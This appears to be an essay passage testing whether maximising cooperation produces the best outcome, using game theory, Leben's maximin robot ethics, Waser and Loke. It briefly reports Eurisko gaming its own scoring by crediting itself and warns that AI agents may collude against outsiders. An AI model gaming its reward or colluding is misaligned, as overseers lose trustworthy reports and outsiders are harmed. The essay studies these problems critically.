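# Does Maximising Cooperation Always Produce the Best Outcome? The Claim and Its Counterexamples

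## The claim and what is needed to test it

Several writers on ethics hold that morality is fundamentally about cooperation, and some of them conclude that the right rule to live by is the one that produces the most cooperation. The idea is plausible because trade, common defence and promise-keeping all depend on people doing their part when they could profit by not doing it, and much of what ordinary morality condemns is a failure to do one's part.

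In *Evolution and Moral Realism*, the philosophers Sterelny and Fraser (2017) defend a related but more careful view. They argue that moral thinking evolved partly to track the conditions under which people can cooperate profitably. On their account, moral truths are maxims that belong to near-optimal sets of norms, which are sets that would bring a group high and suitably shared profits from cooperation if adopted. The forum post *Morality as Cooperation Part II* aims to find moral codes that selfish agents would keep to and that would let humans and AI live together in peace.

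None of this settles whether more cooperation always produces a better outcome. Game theory, the mathematical study of choices whose results depend on what others choose, is a natural way to check because it requires writing down what each person gets. The usual starting point is the game where the case for cooperation looks strongest.

### The prisoner's dilemma

Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher of the Rand Corporation usually get the credit for discovering the prisoner's dilemma. In early 1950 they had two colleagues play it a hundred times in a row. Albert Tucker later added the prison story to make the idea easier for an audience of psychologists to understand.

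The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Prisoner's Dilemma* (1997) opens with a version of the dilemma in which police have arrested Tanya and Cinque for robbing a bank and put them in separate cells. A prosecutor makes each the same offer. If one confesses while the other stays silent, the confessor goes free and the other serves a long sentence. If both confess, both go to prison but get early parole. If both stay silent, the prosecutor has to settle for token sentences on a firearms charge. Game theorists label staying silent "cooperate" (with the accomplice, not the police) and confessing "defect".

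In each cell below, the first number is Row's payoff and the second is Column's. Higher payoffs are better.

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **Row defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

The four payoffs have standard names. T, the temptation, is what a player gets for defecting on a cooperator (5). R is the reward each player gets for mutual cooperation (3), P is the punishment each gets for mutual defection (1), and S is the "sucker's payoff" for cooperating with a defector (0). Any game with T > R > P > S has the same structure.

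If Column cooperates, Row gets 3 for cooperating and 5 for defecting. If Column defects, Row gets 0 for cooperating and 1 for defecting. Row does better by defecting either way, and the same is true for Column, so two players who look after their own interests both defect and get 1 each. Mutual defection is the game's only Nash equilibrium, a combination of choices in which no player can gain by changing only their own choice. But both players would get 3 if they both cooperated, so moving from mutual defection to mutual cooperation would be a Pareto improvement, a change that makes someone better off and nobody worse off.

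Ordinary exchange can have the same structure. Bill has a blue cap and wants a red one, while Rose has a red cap and wants a blue one. Say each values their own cap at 1 and the other's at 3. If they swap, each ends up with 3, and if both keep their caps, each has 1. If only one gives a cap away, the giver has 0 and the other has 4. Each does better by keeping their cap, whatever the other does, but if both keep, they miss the gain from trade.

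According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, David Gauthier and others concluded that we can learn something important about the nature of morality from the game. A moral rule that got both players to cooperate would leave each of them better off than if both acted out of self-interest.

### Three versions of the rule

"Produce the most cooperation" can mean several things, and the differences matter as soon as the players are not both well-behaved.

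The *always-cooperate rule* is the simplest. An agent who follows it, called an unconditional cooperator, cooperates whatever the other player does. The rule specifies only the agent's own moves, not their results.

The *act-counting rule* requires an agent to maximise the total number of cooperative acts, counting everyone's, including its own. In a single game with a partner whom the agent can't influence, this is equivalent to the rule of always cooperating, since the agent can add only its own act to the count. When the game repeats, the two rules can conflict. Suppose that a partner will defect for the next ten rounds unless the agent defects once now, in which case the partner will cooperate in all ten. The act-counting rule then requires the agent to defect now, which the always-cooperate rule forbids.

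The *universal-adoption rule* is to adopt whatever rule would yield the most cooperation if everyone adopted it. Sterelny and Fraser's account is similar, because they judge norms by what would happen if a group adopted them. But they count the profits of cooperation rather than the number of cooperative acts, and they care how people share those profits. An example in which many cooperative acts produce very little profit is therefore a problem for the universal-adoption rule as worded here, but much less of one for their account.

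The universal-adoption rule often fails to pick a single winner. If everyone always cooperates, every move is cooperative. Provided nobody makes a mistake, the same is true if everyone plays tit for tat, which means cooperating in the first round and then copying the partner's last move. Tit for tat is a conditional cooperator's strategy, since its moves depend on what the partner has done. The two strategies tie under the universal-adoption rule, but they prescribe very different behaviour towards a partner who follows neither.

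### What "best" can mean

The other half of the claim, that cooperation produces the *best* outcome, is just as loose.

If we judge outcomes by the agent's own payoff, the claim faces an immediate problem, because Row does best by defecting while Column cooperates, which gives Row 5. A defender has to reply that Row can't count on getting the 5. That is fair, but it concerns what Row can expect, not which outcome is best for Row.

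Pareto improvement is a more impartial test, but it often gives no answer. It ranks mutual cooperation above mutual defection. It can't rank mutual cooperation against the outcome in which Row defects alone, since switching between them makes one player better off and the other worse off.

Total payoff, the sum of what the players get, does rank the outcomes. It is 6 when both players cooperate, 5 when only one defects and 2 when both defect. So each additional cooperator raises the total in this game, the first by 3 and the second by 1.

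But the players' payoffs may not be all that matters. *Evolutionary mechanisms that promote cooperation may not promote social welfare* (2024) defines social welfare broadly as a population's total payoff, including all the costs of inducing people to change their behaviour. Counting these costs matters because, in some cases the paper models, an incentive scheme achieves a high level of cooperation while welfare falls. *Social welfare optimisation under institutional reward and punishment* (2026) also subtracts what an institution spends on incentives from the population's total payoff.

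A complete measure also has to include outsiders, people who are affected by the outcome but make no move in the game. *CoopEval* (2026), a benchmark of ways to sustain cooperation among AI agents, cautions that agents may "cooperate" with one another while disregarding everyone else's interests, as they do when they collude. Full social welfare is therefore the sum of benefits to everyone affected, including outsiders, minus the cost of any incentives.

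Adding Row's and Column's payoffs makes sense only if a 3 for Row and a 3 for Column stand for the same amount of the same thing, and in many textbook matrices they don't. In the simplest version that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes, the numbers only rank the outcomes. A payoff of 5 is better than a payoff of 3, but by no specified amount. A ranking is enough to show that a player does better by defecting, and to find Nash equilibria and Pareto improvements, because none of this involves comparing Row's payoffs with Column's. Oye (1985), in *Explaining Cooperation Under Anarchy*, a study of how states cooperate without a world government, notes that in theory only the ranking matters in a game played once.

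The outcome with the highest total can change even when each player's ranking of the outcomes does not. If T rises from 5 to 10 and the other payoffs stay the same, the rankings don't change, so this is still the same game if the numbers only rank outcomes. But a lone defection now totals 10, against 6 for mutual cooperation. If instead the original numbers are kept but all of Column's are multiplied by ten, as if they were counted in ten-pence pieces rather than pounds, mutual cooperation totals 33, and the outcome in which Row cooperates and Column defects totals 50.

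Anyone who says that cooperation maximises the total is therefore assuming that the numbers measure something, such as money or years of life, in units common to both players. That assumption may be reasonable in a given case, but it has to be added to the story about the prisoners.

### Where the claim is right

Grant comparable units, and there is a class of cases in which the claim is simply correct:

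- Both players follow the rule.
- 2R is greater than T + S, so that the pair can't do better by taking turns at defecting on each other.
- Nobody outside the game gains or loses by the outcome.
- Cooperation costs nothing to secure, so there are no rewards to pay and no police to fund.

The matrix above meets the condition on payoffs, since 6 is greater than 5. If the other conditions hold too, the measures no longer conflict. Mutual cooperation has the highest total, and with no outsiders and no enforcement costs the highest total is also the highest social welfare. No change from it would be a Pareto improvement. Mutual cooperation also gives the agent the higher payoff if both players are going to follow the same rule, because the cells with a 5 and a 0 drop out and each player is comparing 3 with 1. All three versions of the rule therefore lead to mutual cooperation here. The same reasoning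 applies to many everyday situations, including that of Bill and Rose, who should swap caps.

The result extends to groups. Suppose four people have 10 each, and each can either keep the money or put it into a pot, which a banker triples and divides equally among all four. Someone who contributes 10 gets 7.5 of it back and so loses 2.5, while the other three gain 7.5 each. Each person is therefore always better off keeping the money, but every contribution raises the group's total by 20. If all contribute, each has 30, and if nobody does, each has 10. Molander, whose work the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy follows here, defines a prisoner's dilemma with many players by three conditions, one of which is that the total rises each time someone switches from defecting to cooperating. Where that condition holds, universal cooperation gives the highest total.

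Kuhn and Moresi (1995), in *Pure and Utilitarian Prisoner's Dilemmas*, complained that a good definition of the game is surprisingly hard to find, because authors typically tell a story, print a matrix and stop there. The definition matters here because the ranking T > R > P > S does not guarantee that mutual cooperation has the highest total. Some authors also require R to be at least the average of T and S, and a reader who meets only their examples will think that mutual cooperation has the highest total in every prisoner's dilemma.

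The condition that both players follow the rule also matters more than it seems to. With the payoffs above, a player who cooperates alone still raises the total from 2 to 5. The cooperator drops from 1 to 0 while the defector rises from 1 to 5, so this is not a Pareto improvement, though someone who cares only about the total should welcome it. With other payoffs, a lone cooperator can lower the total. If T = 5, R = 4, P = 3 and S = 0, the game is still a prisoner's dilemma and 2R is still greater than T + S, but mutual defection totals 6 and a lone cooperator brings the total down to 5. To rule this out, P must be no higher than the average of T and S. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry, no one is known to make that part of the definition.

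### When the label misleads

The word "cooperate" sounds like praise. In a payoff matrix it is the name of a row or a column, and there are games in which the praise is undeserved. In the game that game theorists call Deadlock, the payoffs can look like this:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 1, 1 | 0, 3 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 0 | 2, 2 |

Defecting is the better reply to either move, as in the prisoner's dilemma, but here mutual "defection" gives each player 2 and mutual "cooperation" gives each only 1. Two players who maximise cooperation, under any of the three versions of the rule, reach the outcome with the lowest total payoff. Switching to mutual defection would be a Pareto improvement.

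Oye's examples come from international politics. If the United States and the Soviet Union both prefer an arms race to arms control, coordinating their policies can't produce a gain for both. In such cases, he argues, the word "cooperation" no longer applies. He also cites the international relations scholar Harrison Wagner's advice that anyone who sees a conflict should suspect Deadlock before asking why the parties missed a common interest.

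A defender of the claim can follow Oye and count a move as cooperation only if it contributes to a mutual gain. Deadlock is then no longer a counterexample. But an agent must now know the payoffs before it can tell which move is cooperative, and "maximise cooperation" means only "bring about mutual gains where there are any". It is clearer to use "cooperate" and "defect" only as names for the moves and judge the moves by their outcomes.

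### When one player's gains don't count

Even a real mutual gain may be worth less than it looks. In *The True Prisoner's Dilemma* (2008), Yudkowsky begins by objecting that the prison story asks readers to pretend they are entirely selfish, which people can't do. Most readers feel something for the accomplice who would serve the long sentence, so they don't prefer defecting on a cooperator to mutual cooperation, and their actual payoffs are not those of a prisoner's dilemma.

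His replacement example removes the sympathy. Four billion people have a fatal disease, and only one substance can cure it. Humanity can produce the substance only by working with a paperclip maximiser, an artificial agent from another dimension that cares only about the number of paperclips in its own universe. The maximiser can turn the same substance into paperclips. The two sides meet only once, and each gets one chance to seize an extra share, but doing so destroys some of the substance.

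| | Maximiser cooperates | Maximiser defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Humans cooperate** | 2 billion lives, 2 paperclips | 0 lives, 3 paperclips |
| **Humans defect** | 3 billion lives, 0 paperclips | 1 billion lives, 1 paperclip |

Each side ranks the outcomes exactly as the players of an ordinary prisoner's dilemma do. Both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection, so by their own preferences the first is a Pareto improvement on the second. But Yudkowsky stipulates that the maximiser feels no pleasure at gaining paperclips and is not hurt by losing them or by being betrayed. If its gains have no moral worth, the best outcome is the one in which humans defect and the maximiser cooperates. Compared with that outcome, mutual cooperation saves a billion fewer lives and produces two more paperclips.

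The case has to be contrived because it needs a player whose interests count for nothing. It shows only that an outcome can be good for both players, by their own rankings, without being morally best, but that is hard to dispute. Nobody can tell from the payoffs whether an outcome is morally best until they have decided whose gains count and for how much.

Yudkowsky objects to the feeling that mutual cooperation is "nice or good in itself". In his example, it is valuable only because it cures two billion people, while mutual defection would cure one billion. If humans could defect while the maximiser cooperated, they would cure three billion. Yet he does not conclude that humanity should defect. He thinks that two rational agents can sometimes reach mutual cooperation even in a single game, when each will cooperate if it expects the other to do the same.

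## Robot ethics that judge moral rules by the cooperation they produce

Yudkowsky values mutual cooperation only for the lives it saves. Some writers on machine ethics instead use cooperation to decide which moral rules are worth having. The philosopher Derek Leben makes the fullest case for this in *Ethics for Robots* (2019), where he tries to work out what rules should guide self-driving cars, rescue drones and other machines whose decisions can hurt people.

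The argument is that moral judgement evolved because it got self-interested organisms to cooperate, and that moral theories such as utilitarianism are attempts to solve the same problem more consistently. We should therefore program machines with whichever theory solves it most effectively. That theory is a version of the philosopher John Rawls's contractarianism, and its central rule, maximin, is to choose the outcome whose worst-off person is best off.

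Leben defines a cooperation problem as a situation in which selfish choices lead to an outcome that everyone likes less than another available outcome. A moral rule passes his test if it leads to an outcome that every player prefers to the result of selfish play, regardless of how many cooperative acts it produces. The game Deadlock is therefore not a counterexample to his view, because selfish play already gives both players more than mutual "cooperation" would.

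### Why morality would be for cooperation

The evidence for the evolutionary premise uses a method from biology. In the 1970s John Krebs and his colleagues wrote equations for how a bird should forage to get the most food for the least energy. They then ran laboratory experiments that varied the size of the prey and the effort of catching it, and the behaviour of great tits matched the equations surprisingly well. This was evidence that the behaviour was an adaptation to the problem of foraging efficiently.

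Leben tries the same approach with morality. The problem is the repeated prisoner's dilemma, and the solution is something like tit for tat, which has done well in computer tournaments. The behaviour to explain is a pair of rules he finds in people's moral intuitions. One forbids harming someone who has done no harm, and the other permits harming someone who has. Tit for tat likewise cooperates with cooperators and defects on defectors. He thinks this resemblance would be very unlikely if cooperation problems had played no part in the history of moral judgement.

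He admits that this argument is not conclusive. The intuition also matches tit for tat only loosely, since it merely permits retaliation while tit for tat always retaliates, and rules this simple could resemble each other for many reasons. The premise is still popular. When he polled his audience at a 2017 meeting of moral psychologists, all but one person agreed with it.

But they agreed about where moral judgement came from, and that isn't enough to provide a standard for judging moral rules. A taste for sugar, for example, probably evolved because it led our ancestors to energy-rich food, but it doesn't follow that the best diet is the one with the most energy.

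Leben argues that every "ought" depends on a goal. An engineer can say that a glass suspension bridge is objectively worse than a steel one because everyone assumes a bridge should stay up. A patient with an infection ought to take antibiotics, given that the patient wants to recover. He thinks moral rules work the same way. In an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll, he described them as "if-then" statements and agreed that one state of the world can't be called better than another apart from the goals people share.

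In Plato's *Republic*, Gyges finds a ring that makes him invisible, so he can wrong people without risk of punishment. On Leben's view Gyges still acts wrongly, much as a chess player can depart from a known strategy whether or not they care about it. But Leben accepts the awkward consequence that Gyges has no practical reason to stop if he can go on exploiting others for ever. Most people can't do that, and for them morality is almost always a better way to pursue their long-term interests than force.

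### How two rival rules fare

Programming machines with tit for tat might encourage cooperation, but Leben concedes that the strategy gives no answer when helping one person means failing another. Suppose a runaway train will kill five people unless someone diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. None of the six has defected on anybody, so tit for tat recommends cooperating with all of them, which is impossible. Leben also doesn't want machines simply to learn from human judgements, because they would learn human prejudices too. He is looking for a general rule that produces cooperation where it is possible and still gives an answer where it isn't.

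One candidate is the utilitarian rule, which he treats as "choose the outcome with the highest total payoff". It selects mutual cooperation in an ordinary prisoner's dilemma. He then greatly raises one player's temptation payoff and calls the result the Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma. Ethan's payoff comes first in each cell.

| | Sean cooperates | Sean defects |
|---|---|---|
| **Ethan cooperates** | 2, 2 | 0, 1000 |
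| **Ethan defects** | 3, 0 | 1, 1 |

Each player still does better by defecting, and both still prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. But the total payoff is now highest when Sean exploits Ethan, so the utilitarian rule requires Ethan to accept this. Leben considers this a failure because a moral theory should never recommend exploitation in place of cooperation.

A utilitarian can reply that mutual cooperation isn't the best outcome in this game. The game breaks the condition on payoffs from the previous section, since mutual cooperation totals 4 and exploitation totals 1000. Moving from exploitation to mutual cooperation gives Ethan 2 more, while Sean loses 998. If the numbers measure something real in common units, such as years of healthy life, that is a large loss. Leben notes that he has switched here from payoffs that only rank outcomes to payoffs that measure amounts, and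 that a reader might object. The example shows that the utilitarian rule doesn't always produce cooperation, but whether that makes the rule worse is the point in dispute.

The other candidate is natural rights libertarianism, under which it is wrong to damage people's life, health, liberty or property without their consent, but nobody has a duty to help. Leben thinks it produces cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma, because a player who exploits the other gains from the other's loss, which is a violation of rights under the theory.

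He says it fails in the Stag Hunt. Two hunters can catch a stag together, worth 2 to each, or each can catch a hare alone, worth 1. A hunter who goes after the stag alone gets 0. A hunter who chooses the hare gets 1 whatever the other does, so they aren't profiting at the other's expense, and the theory gives them no reason to cooperate.

The libertarian rule may do even worse than this. Leben uses David Hume's story of two farmers whose corn ripens a day apart to illustrate the prisoner's dilemma. Each would gain if both helped with both harvests, but neither trusts the other to return the favour, so neither helps and both lose their corn. Under the libertarian rule, a farmer who stays at home violates no rights and has no duty to help, so the rule permits defection in Leben's own example of the dilemma it is supposed to solve.

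### What maximin selects

Rawls asked what principles people would agree to behind a "veil of ignorance", where they know general facts about human beings but not their own age, ethnicity, beliefs or plans. In Leben's example, nobody would agree to enslave all Norwegians, because they might turn out to be Norwegian. Rawls concluded that self-interested people in this position would want the worst-off person to do as well as possible.

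To apply maximin to the matrix with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, find the lower payoff in each cell. It is 3 if both players cooperate, 0 if only one does and 1 if both defect. The highest of these is 3, so maximin selects mutual cooperation. In both the Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma and the Stag Hunt, the lower payoff is 2 for mutual cooperation and at most 1 elsewhere, so maximin selects mutual cooperation again. Leben's verdicts on the three rules are these:

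| | Prisoner's dilemma | Repugnant version | Stag Hunt |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest total** | Cooperation | Exploitation | Cooperation |
| **Respect for rights** | Cooperation | Cooperation | No reason to cooperate |
| **Maximin** | Cooperation | Cooperation | Cooperation |

Comparing one person's payoff with another's requires common units, so Leben counts only what Rawls called primary goods, which people need whatever else they want: life, health, opportunity and essential resources. He assumes that everyone values these equally, but he says a machine should give up this assumption when an informed person chooses otherwise, for example by buying cigarettes.

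Game theorists also use "maximin" in a different sense. A player who follows a *maximin strategy* picks the move whose worst possible result for them is least bad. In the same matrix, Row could get 0 by cooperating but is sure of at least 1 by defecting, so the maximin strategy is to defect. This strategy considers the player's own lowest payoff across the partner's possible moves, whereas Leben's rule considers the lowest payoff across people.

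This matters because a player controls only one of the two moves. If Row knows that Column will defect, Row can bring about either 0 for itself and 5 for Column, or 1 each. Leben's maximin rule prefers 1 each, so Row should defect. If Row knows that Column will cooperate, Row can bring about either 3 each, or 5 for itself and 0 for Column. The rule prefers 3 each, so Row should cooperate. Maximin therefore makes a player who knows the partner's move a conditional cooperator. If Row doesn't know what Column will do, either move could leave someone with 0, and maximin alone can't decide. The rule selects mutual cooperation outright only for someone who can settle both moves, or for players who can count on each other to follow it.

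### Does maximin always produce cooperation?

When two outcomes have the same lowest payoff, Leben sets aside one instance of it from each and compares the next lowest. This procedure, called leximin, picks payoffs of 1, 2, 2 over payoffs of 1, 1, 2. Leben claims that it produces cooperation in any cooperation game.

The claim can fail when the players' payoffs are unequal, as they are here:

| | Column cooperates | Column defects |
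|---|---|---|
| **Row cooperates** | 2, 6 | 0, 7 |
| **Row defects** | 3, 3 | 1, 5 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma because each player does better by defecting, yet both prefer mutual cooperation to mutual defection. The lower of the two payoffs is 2 if both cooperate and 3 if Row defects while Column cooperates, so maximin selects the outcome in which Row exploits Column. Column then gets 3, less than the 5 it would get if both defected.

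Leben can avoid this problem because he thinks we should measure how much people gain or lose rather than what they end up with. If we measure from mutual defection, mutual cooperation gives each player a gain of 1, while in every other outcome at least one player gains nothing or loses. Maximin therefore selects mutual cooperation. More generally, if there is an outcome in which everyone gains, maximin will select that outcome or another in which everyone gains. The smallest gain in the first outcome is above zero, and maximin can only select an outcome whose smallest gain is at least as large.

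The drawback of counting gains and losses is that it protects people who start with a lot. In one of Leben's examples, one person has 90 units of health and five others have 5 each. A machine can bring all six to 30, or it can raise the healthy person to 99 and the others to 10. If the machine applies maximin to final amounts, it brings everyone to 30. If it applies maximin to changes, it chooses the second option, because the first would take 60 units from the healthy person. Leben accepts this result because he thinks it is wrong to make one person worse off to improve things for others. So the version of maximin that reliably produces cooperation can leave the people who were worst off with much less than they could have had.

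### From "most cooperative" to "best"

Suppose that some version of maximin does produce cooperation wherever cooperation is possible. It may still not be the best rule. Consider a choice between two outcomes for four people:

| | Ann | Ben | Cat | Dan | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Outcome A** | 1 | 9 | 9 | 9 | 28 |
| **Outcome B** | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 8 |

Maximin picks B, which gives Ann 1 more than A does and the other three 7 less each. That might be right if a person with 1 starves and a person with 2 has just enough to live on. Maximin produces cooperation, but that is no reason to prefer B. If all four would have nothing without an agreement, both A and B leave everyone better off than selfish play would, so a rule that picked either would pass Leben's test.

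Other rules also pass the test. One is to choose the outcome with the highest total among those that leave everyone better off than selfish play would, or, if there are none, the highest total available. This rule selects mutual cooperation in all three of Leben's games, gives an answer in the train case, and also picks A. It guarantees cooperation by construction, which contradicts Leben's claim that contractarianism is the only procedure that guarantees it in every situation. His comparison shows only that maximin beats two rivals.

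The appeal to shared goals doesn't help much either. Patients want antibiotics because they want to be healthy, and Hume's farmers want each other's help because they want their corn harvested. If the shared goal is the benefit that cooperation brings, we should judge a rule by how much of that benefit people get and who gets it. Cooperation would then be evidence that a rule is good, but not the standard for judging it. Judging rules by the cooperation they produce also ignores people outside the group. In *AI and Society*, the computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers agrees that ethics helps a society by supporting trust and cooperation, but says history shows that a society with both may still treat outsiders badly.

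### Harsanyi's objection

The economist John Harsanyi attacked maximin using Rawls's own set-up. He argued that if people behind the veil are self-interested, they should reason like sensible gamblers, multiplying each possible payoff by its probability and adding up the results. Someone with an equal chance of being Ann, Ben, Cat or Dan can expect 7 from A and 2 from B, and should choose A. Since the average is the total divided by the number of people, this reasoning leads to a kind of utilitarianism.

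Leben accepts that a self-interested person should go by expected value. Following Rawls, he replies by making the veil "thicker", so that people behind it know which payoffs are possible but not how many people will receive each. They know that somebody in A gets 1 and somebody gets 9, but for all they know almost everyone gets 1. They can't work out the odds, so they should play safe and choose B.

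This reply needs a reason for hiding the numbers, since they aren't personal details that could bias anyone. Leben argues that hiding them makes everyone's interests identical and so produces the most cooperation. He adds that maximin handles the Repugnant Prisoner's Dilemma, where adding up payoffs fails. His argument is consistent, but it will persuade only someone who already accepts cooperation as the standard. Someone asking which outcome is best for four people will want to know that there are four of them and that three would have 9.

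Instead of playing safe, even a person who doesn't know the numbers could treat 1 and 9 as equally likely, expect 5 from A, and still prefer A to B.

The number of people who die also matters when the lowest payoffs are tied. In the train case, Leben gives each person who dies a payoff of −99 and each survivor 0. Five people die if nobody diverts the train, and one dies if someone does. The lowest payoff is −99 either way, so leximin sets aside one −99 from each option, compares the rest, and favours saving the five. But if the single person's payoff from dying were −100, the lowest payoff would be −100 if the train is diverted and −99 if it isn't, so the rule would let the five die.

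### Cooperation as a machine's goal

Leben uses cooperation to choose among moral rules. Mark Waser (2014), in *Implementing a Safe “Seed” Self*, would build cooperation into a machine's goal. He takes that goal from the psychologist Jonathan Haidt's definition of morality, "to suppress or regulate selfishness and make cooperative social life possible". He would reinforce the goal with moral emotions that can overrule the machine's calculations and that the machine can't edit.

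The ban on editing addresses a problem seen in Eurisko, an early learning program that could rewrite its own rules. One of these rules got a near-perfect score by listing itself as a co-discoverer whenever the program found something valuable.

Haidt's definition requires only that cooperative social life be possible, not that cooperation be maximised. Waser also proposes scoring an action by its effect on other individuals' ability to achieve goals that nearly everyone has, such as survival, self-improvement and community. This measures benefit to others, and a machine could score well on it by leaving people alone.

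In an earlier paper, *What Is Artificial General Intelligence?*, Waser (2009) went further and proposed extending the definition of intelligence to include the desire to live and work together in an inclusive community. He wrote that if we did so, there would be no existential risk to anyone. But a new definition can't make a machine safer, because a powerful machine without that desire would be just as dangerous even if it no longer counted as intelligent.

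Waser had also argued that any sufficiently far-sighted intelligence would learn to consider others, because everyone soon turns against those who act selfishly. Fox and Shulman objected that an AI might be too powerful for humans to threaten. Waser replies that many diverse minds outperform a single enormous one, so being sociable eventually benefits the AI even if no one can threaten it. But even if he is right about diversity, such an AI could get it by creating other AIs, so humans might not benefit.

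Waser also concedes that few people share his confidence, and that a badly designed AI could behave like a sociopath for long enough to be a problem. He therefore wants AIs to have built-in emotions, including one that stops any machine from wanting to be without equals. An AI that nobody can threaten is in the position of Gyges, who on Leben's account has no practical reason to behave morally. Waser's solution is to keep the machine from ever wanting that position, which works only if the designers get those emotions right.

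Kuipers considers a simpler way to build cooperation into an agent, which is to change its payoffs by adding a reward for cooperating and a penalty for defecting. In the matrix with payoffs 5, 3, 1 and 0, a reward and a penalty that together exceed 2 make cooperating the better choice whatever the other player does. He admits that the result depends on their size. It also depends on the game, because the same additions would make both players cooperate in Deadlock, where each would get an original payoff of 1 instead of the 2 they would get by both defecting.

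### Machines that meet in public

In *Designed to Cooperate* (2021), Seng Loke worries that delivery robots, cleaning robots and self-driving cars with different owners will increasingly compete for the same pavements, roads and parking spaces. He thinks designers should make them cooperative from the start. For instance, delivery robots from rival firms might go in single file along a narrow pavement to leave room for pedestrians, even if this makes them slower.

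He takes two principles from Immanuel Kant, who held that people should act only on rules they could want everyone to follow. One is to "cooperate first" and consider alternatives only if problems arise. The other is that each machine should ask what action it would want all the machines to take.

In the Stag Hunt, both principles prescribe hunting the stag. Loke then supposes that the rabbit (his version of the hare) is bigger and tastier than the stag, and that each hunter can still catch one alone. If, for example, a rabbit is worth 4 and a share of the stag is worth 3, machines that cooperate first hunt the stag and get 3 each, while machines that do what they would want everyone to do hunt rabbits separately and get 4 each.

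Loke advocates cooperative machines, yet his own example is one in which cooperating gives everyone less. Asking what everyone should do leads to the better result because it means choosing the shared policy with the best outcome, whereas the universal-adoption rule means choosing the policy with the most cooperation. Loke says that a machine which asks this question shows an intention to cooperate even if it then hunts alone, which is a very loose use of "cooperate".

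He defends "cooperate first" as a default because he expects many encounters in cities to resemble the original Stag Hunt. This is plausible for crowded pavements, where robots that obstruct each other all lose time. He also suggests exploring a certificate of cooperativeness for robots that operate in public.

But he recognises that a machine disposed to cooperate can lose out if the other machine doesn't cooperate, through a fault or malice. On a narrow pavement, a robot that always gives way could repeatedly lose its turn to one that never does.

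## Cooperating with a partner who defects

Loke's robot that always gives way is an unconditional cooperator, and the one that never gives way is a constant defector. The case for mutual cooperation in the prisoner's dilemma depended on both players following the same rule, so it doesn't apply when these two meet. The cooperator clearly loses. Whether anyone else loses depends on the payoffs, whether the defector would behave differently with another partner, and whom the defector meets next.

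### Ten rounds with a defector

In a ten-round game with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0, an unconditional cooperator facing a constant defector gets 0 in every round while the defector gets 5. A tit-for-tat player also gets 0 in the first round, but then copies the defector's last move, so both get 1 in each of the other nine rounds.

| Match | First player | Second player | Total | Cooperative acts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
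| **Unconditional cooperator against defector** | 0 | 50 | 50 | 10 |
| **Tit for tat against defector** | 9 | 14 | 23 | 1 |
| **Defector against defector** | 10 | 10 | 20 | 0 |
| **Tit for tat against tit for tat** | 30 | 30 | 60 | 20 |

The players' total is more than twice as high when the cooperator never retaliates, because with these payoffs one player's cooperation raises the total even when the other defects. Cooperating with a partner who always defects is therefore not wasteful.

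Two better objections are that the victim gets 0 but could have had 10 by defecting throughout, and that unconditional cooperation gives the partner an incentive to defect. Suppose the partner chooses whichever strategy scores highest. Against an unconditional cooperator, the partner gets 50 by always defecting and only 30 by always cooperating. Against tit for tat, always defecting gets 14 and always cooperating gets 30. If both players know that there are ten rounds, the best reply to tit for tat is to cooperate nine times and defect in the last round, which gives the partner 32 and the tit-for-tat player 27. Their total is 59, compared with 50 when the victim never retaliates. Unconditional cooperation produces the higher total only if the partner would have defected against anyone.

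In a prisoner's dilemma where P is more than the average of T and S, cooperating with a partner who will defect regardless lowers the pair's total payoff as well as the cooperator's own. With T = 4, R = 3, P = 2 and S = −1, each cooperative move against a defector lowers the cooperator's payoff by 3 and raises the defector's by only 2. Over ten rounds, an unconditional cooperator ends with −10 and the defector with 40, a total of 30. Tit for tat ends with 17 and the defector with 22, a total of 39.

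### What defectors do to a population

The incentive matters more when there are many players and they copy successful strategies. One example is a large population with the original payoffs, where players pair up at random for ten rounds and strategies that score above average become more common.

In a population of only unconditional cooperators and defectors, let q be the share who cooperate. A cooperator gets 30 from each cooperator and 0 from each defector, for an average of 30q. A defector gets 50 from each cooperator and 10 from each defector, for an average of 50q + 10(1 − q), or 10 + 40q. The defector's lead is 10 + 10q, which is positive for every q, so defectors displace cooperators from any starting point. The population's average score falls from 30, when everyone cooperates, to 10, when nobody does. Even someone who cares only about the total therefore has a reason to object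 to unconditional cooperation.

Now replace the unconditional cooperators with tit-for-tat players, and let p be their share.

- A tit-for-tat player averages 30p + 9(1 − p), or 9 + 21p.
- A defector averages 14p + 10(1 − p), or 10 + 4p.

Tit for tat outscores defection when 9 + 21p is greater than 10 + 4p, where p is tit for tat's share of the population. This happens when p is above 1/17, or about 6%. A lone tit-for-tat player among defectors scores 9 to their 10, but above the threshold tit for tat keeps spreading and the average score climbs towards 30. Tit for tat can spread from an even smaller share if its players mostly meet each other.

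The threshold falls as matches get longer. For n rounds, the same calculation gives 1/(2n − 3), which is 1/3 for three rounds and 1/397 for 200. With only two rounds, tit for tat never gets ahead. Tit for tat punishes defectors by ceasing to cooperate, so it needs no funds for punishment, unlike schemes in which players pay to punish.

Unconditional cooperators can survive among tit-for-tat players, since everybody cooperates and gets 30. But they make the population easier to invade. If their share is a, a single newcomer who always defects averages 50a + 14(1 − a), or 14 + 36a, which is more than 30 only when a is greater than 4/9. An unconditional cooperator may be willing to bear their own losses, but by making defection worthwhile they also expose other people to defectors.

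Unconditional cooperation does have the advantage of coping well with mistakes. If one of two unconditional cooperators defects by accident in the first round, both cooperate in the other nine, and their combined score is 59. If one of two tit-for-tat players makes the same mistake, they take turns retaliating for the rest of the match, and each scores 25, for a total of 50. Some later strategies, such as Generous Tit for Tat, therefore sometimes cooperate after the other player defects.

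### Axelrod's tournaments

These calculations allow only two or three strategies. In 1979 the political scientist Robert Axelrod tested a wider range by inviting researchers who had studied the prisoner's dilemma to submit computer programs to play it. Fourteen programs entered, and Axelrod added one that moved at random (Rapoport, Seale and Colman, 2015, *Is Tit-for-Tat the Answer?*). Each program played 200 rounds against every other program and against a copy of itself, scoring 5, 3, 1 or 0 points in each round. The program with the most points over all its matches won.

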